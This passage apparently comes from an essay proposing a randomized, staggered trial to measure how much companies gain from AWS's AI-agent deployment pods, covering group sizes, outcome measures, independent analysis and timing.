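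The groups need to be fairly large because companies vary. If the change in cost has a standard deviation of 20 points among similar companies, comparing two groups of 40 gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 12 or 13 points. With groups of ten, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the same chance. AWS could include 160 companies, since the Innovation Center worked with more than 400 a year.

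The companies should agree on the measures before the draw. For refunds, these could include the total cost per case (counting tokens and staff time), the number of wrong decisions and complaints, and whether the agent is still in use. AWS would have to report on all 160 companies, including any that gave up, because leaving out the failures would bring back the selection problem.

Outsiders should do the analysis. He and his colleagues did this for the software company, which gave them its data but took no part in the analysis or writing. The company stayed anonymous, and AWS's customers could too.

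Some companies in the fourth group would lose patience and hire Caylent or build the agent themselves. AWS should keep them in the comparison, because that is what companies do without an AWS pod. The result would then show how much more customers gain from an AWS pod than from their other options, which is what the next customer needs to know.

This test would not show whether AI itself pays, because all four groups would be using it. A single customer can test that on a smaller scale. If the retailer has six regional refunds desks, it could give the agent to three chosen at random and to the other three three months later. Six desks are too few for a precise answer, but a large effect would probably be visible, and the delay would cost the retailer at most three months of savings at half its desks.

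The main drawback of the larger test is the time it takes. If AWS began in January 2027, it would have the one-year results in early 2028, when AI agents may be able to do much of what a pod does now. But it could publish a first comparison after six and a half months, when the first group's pods would have been gone for five months and half the companies would still be waiting for theirs.
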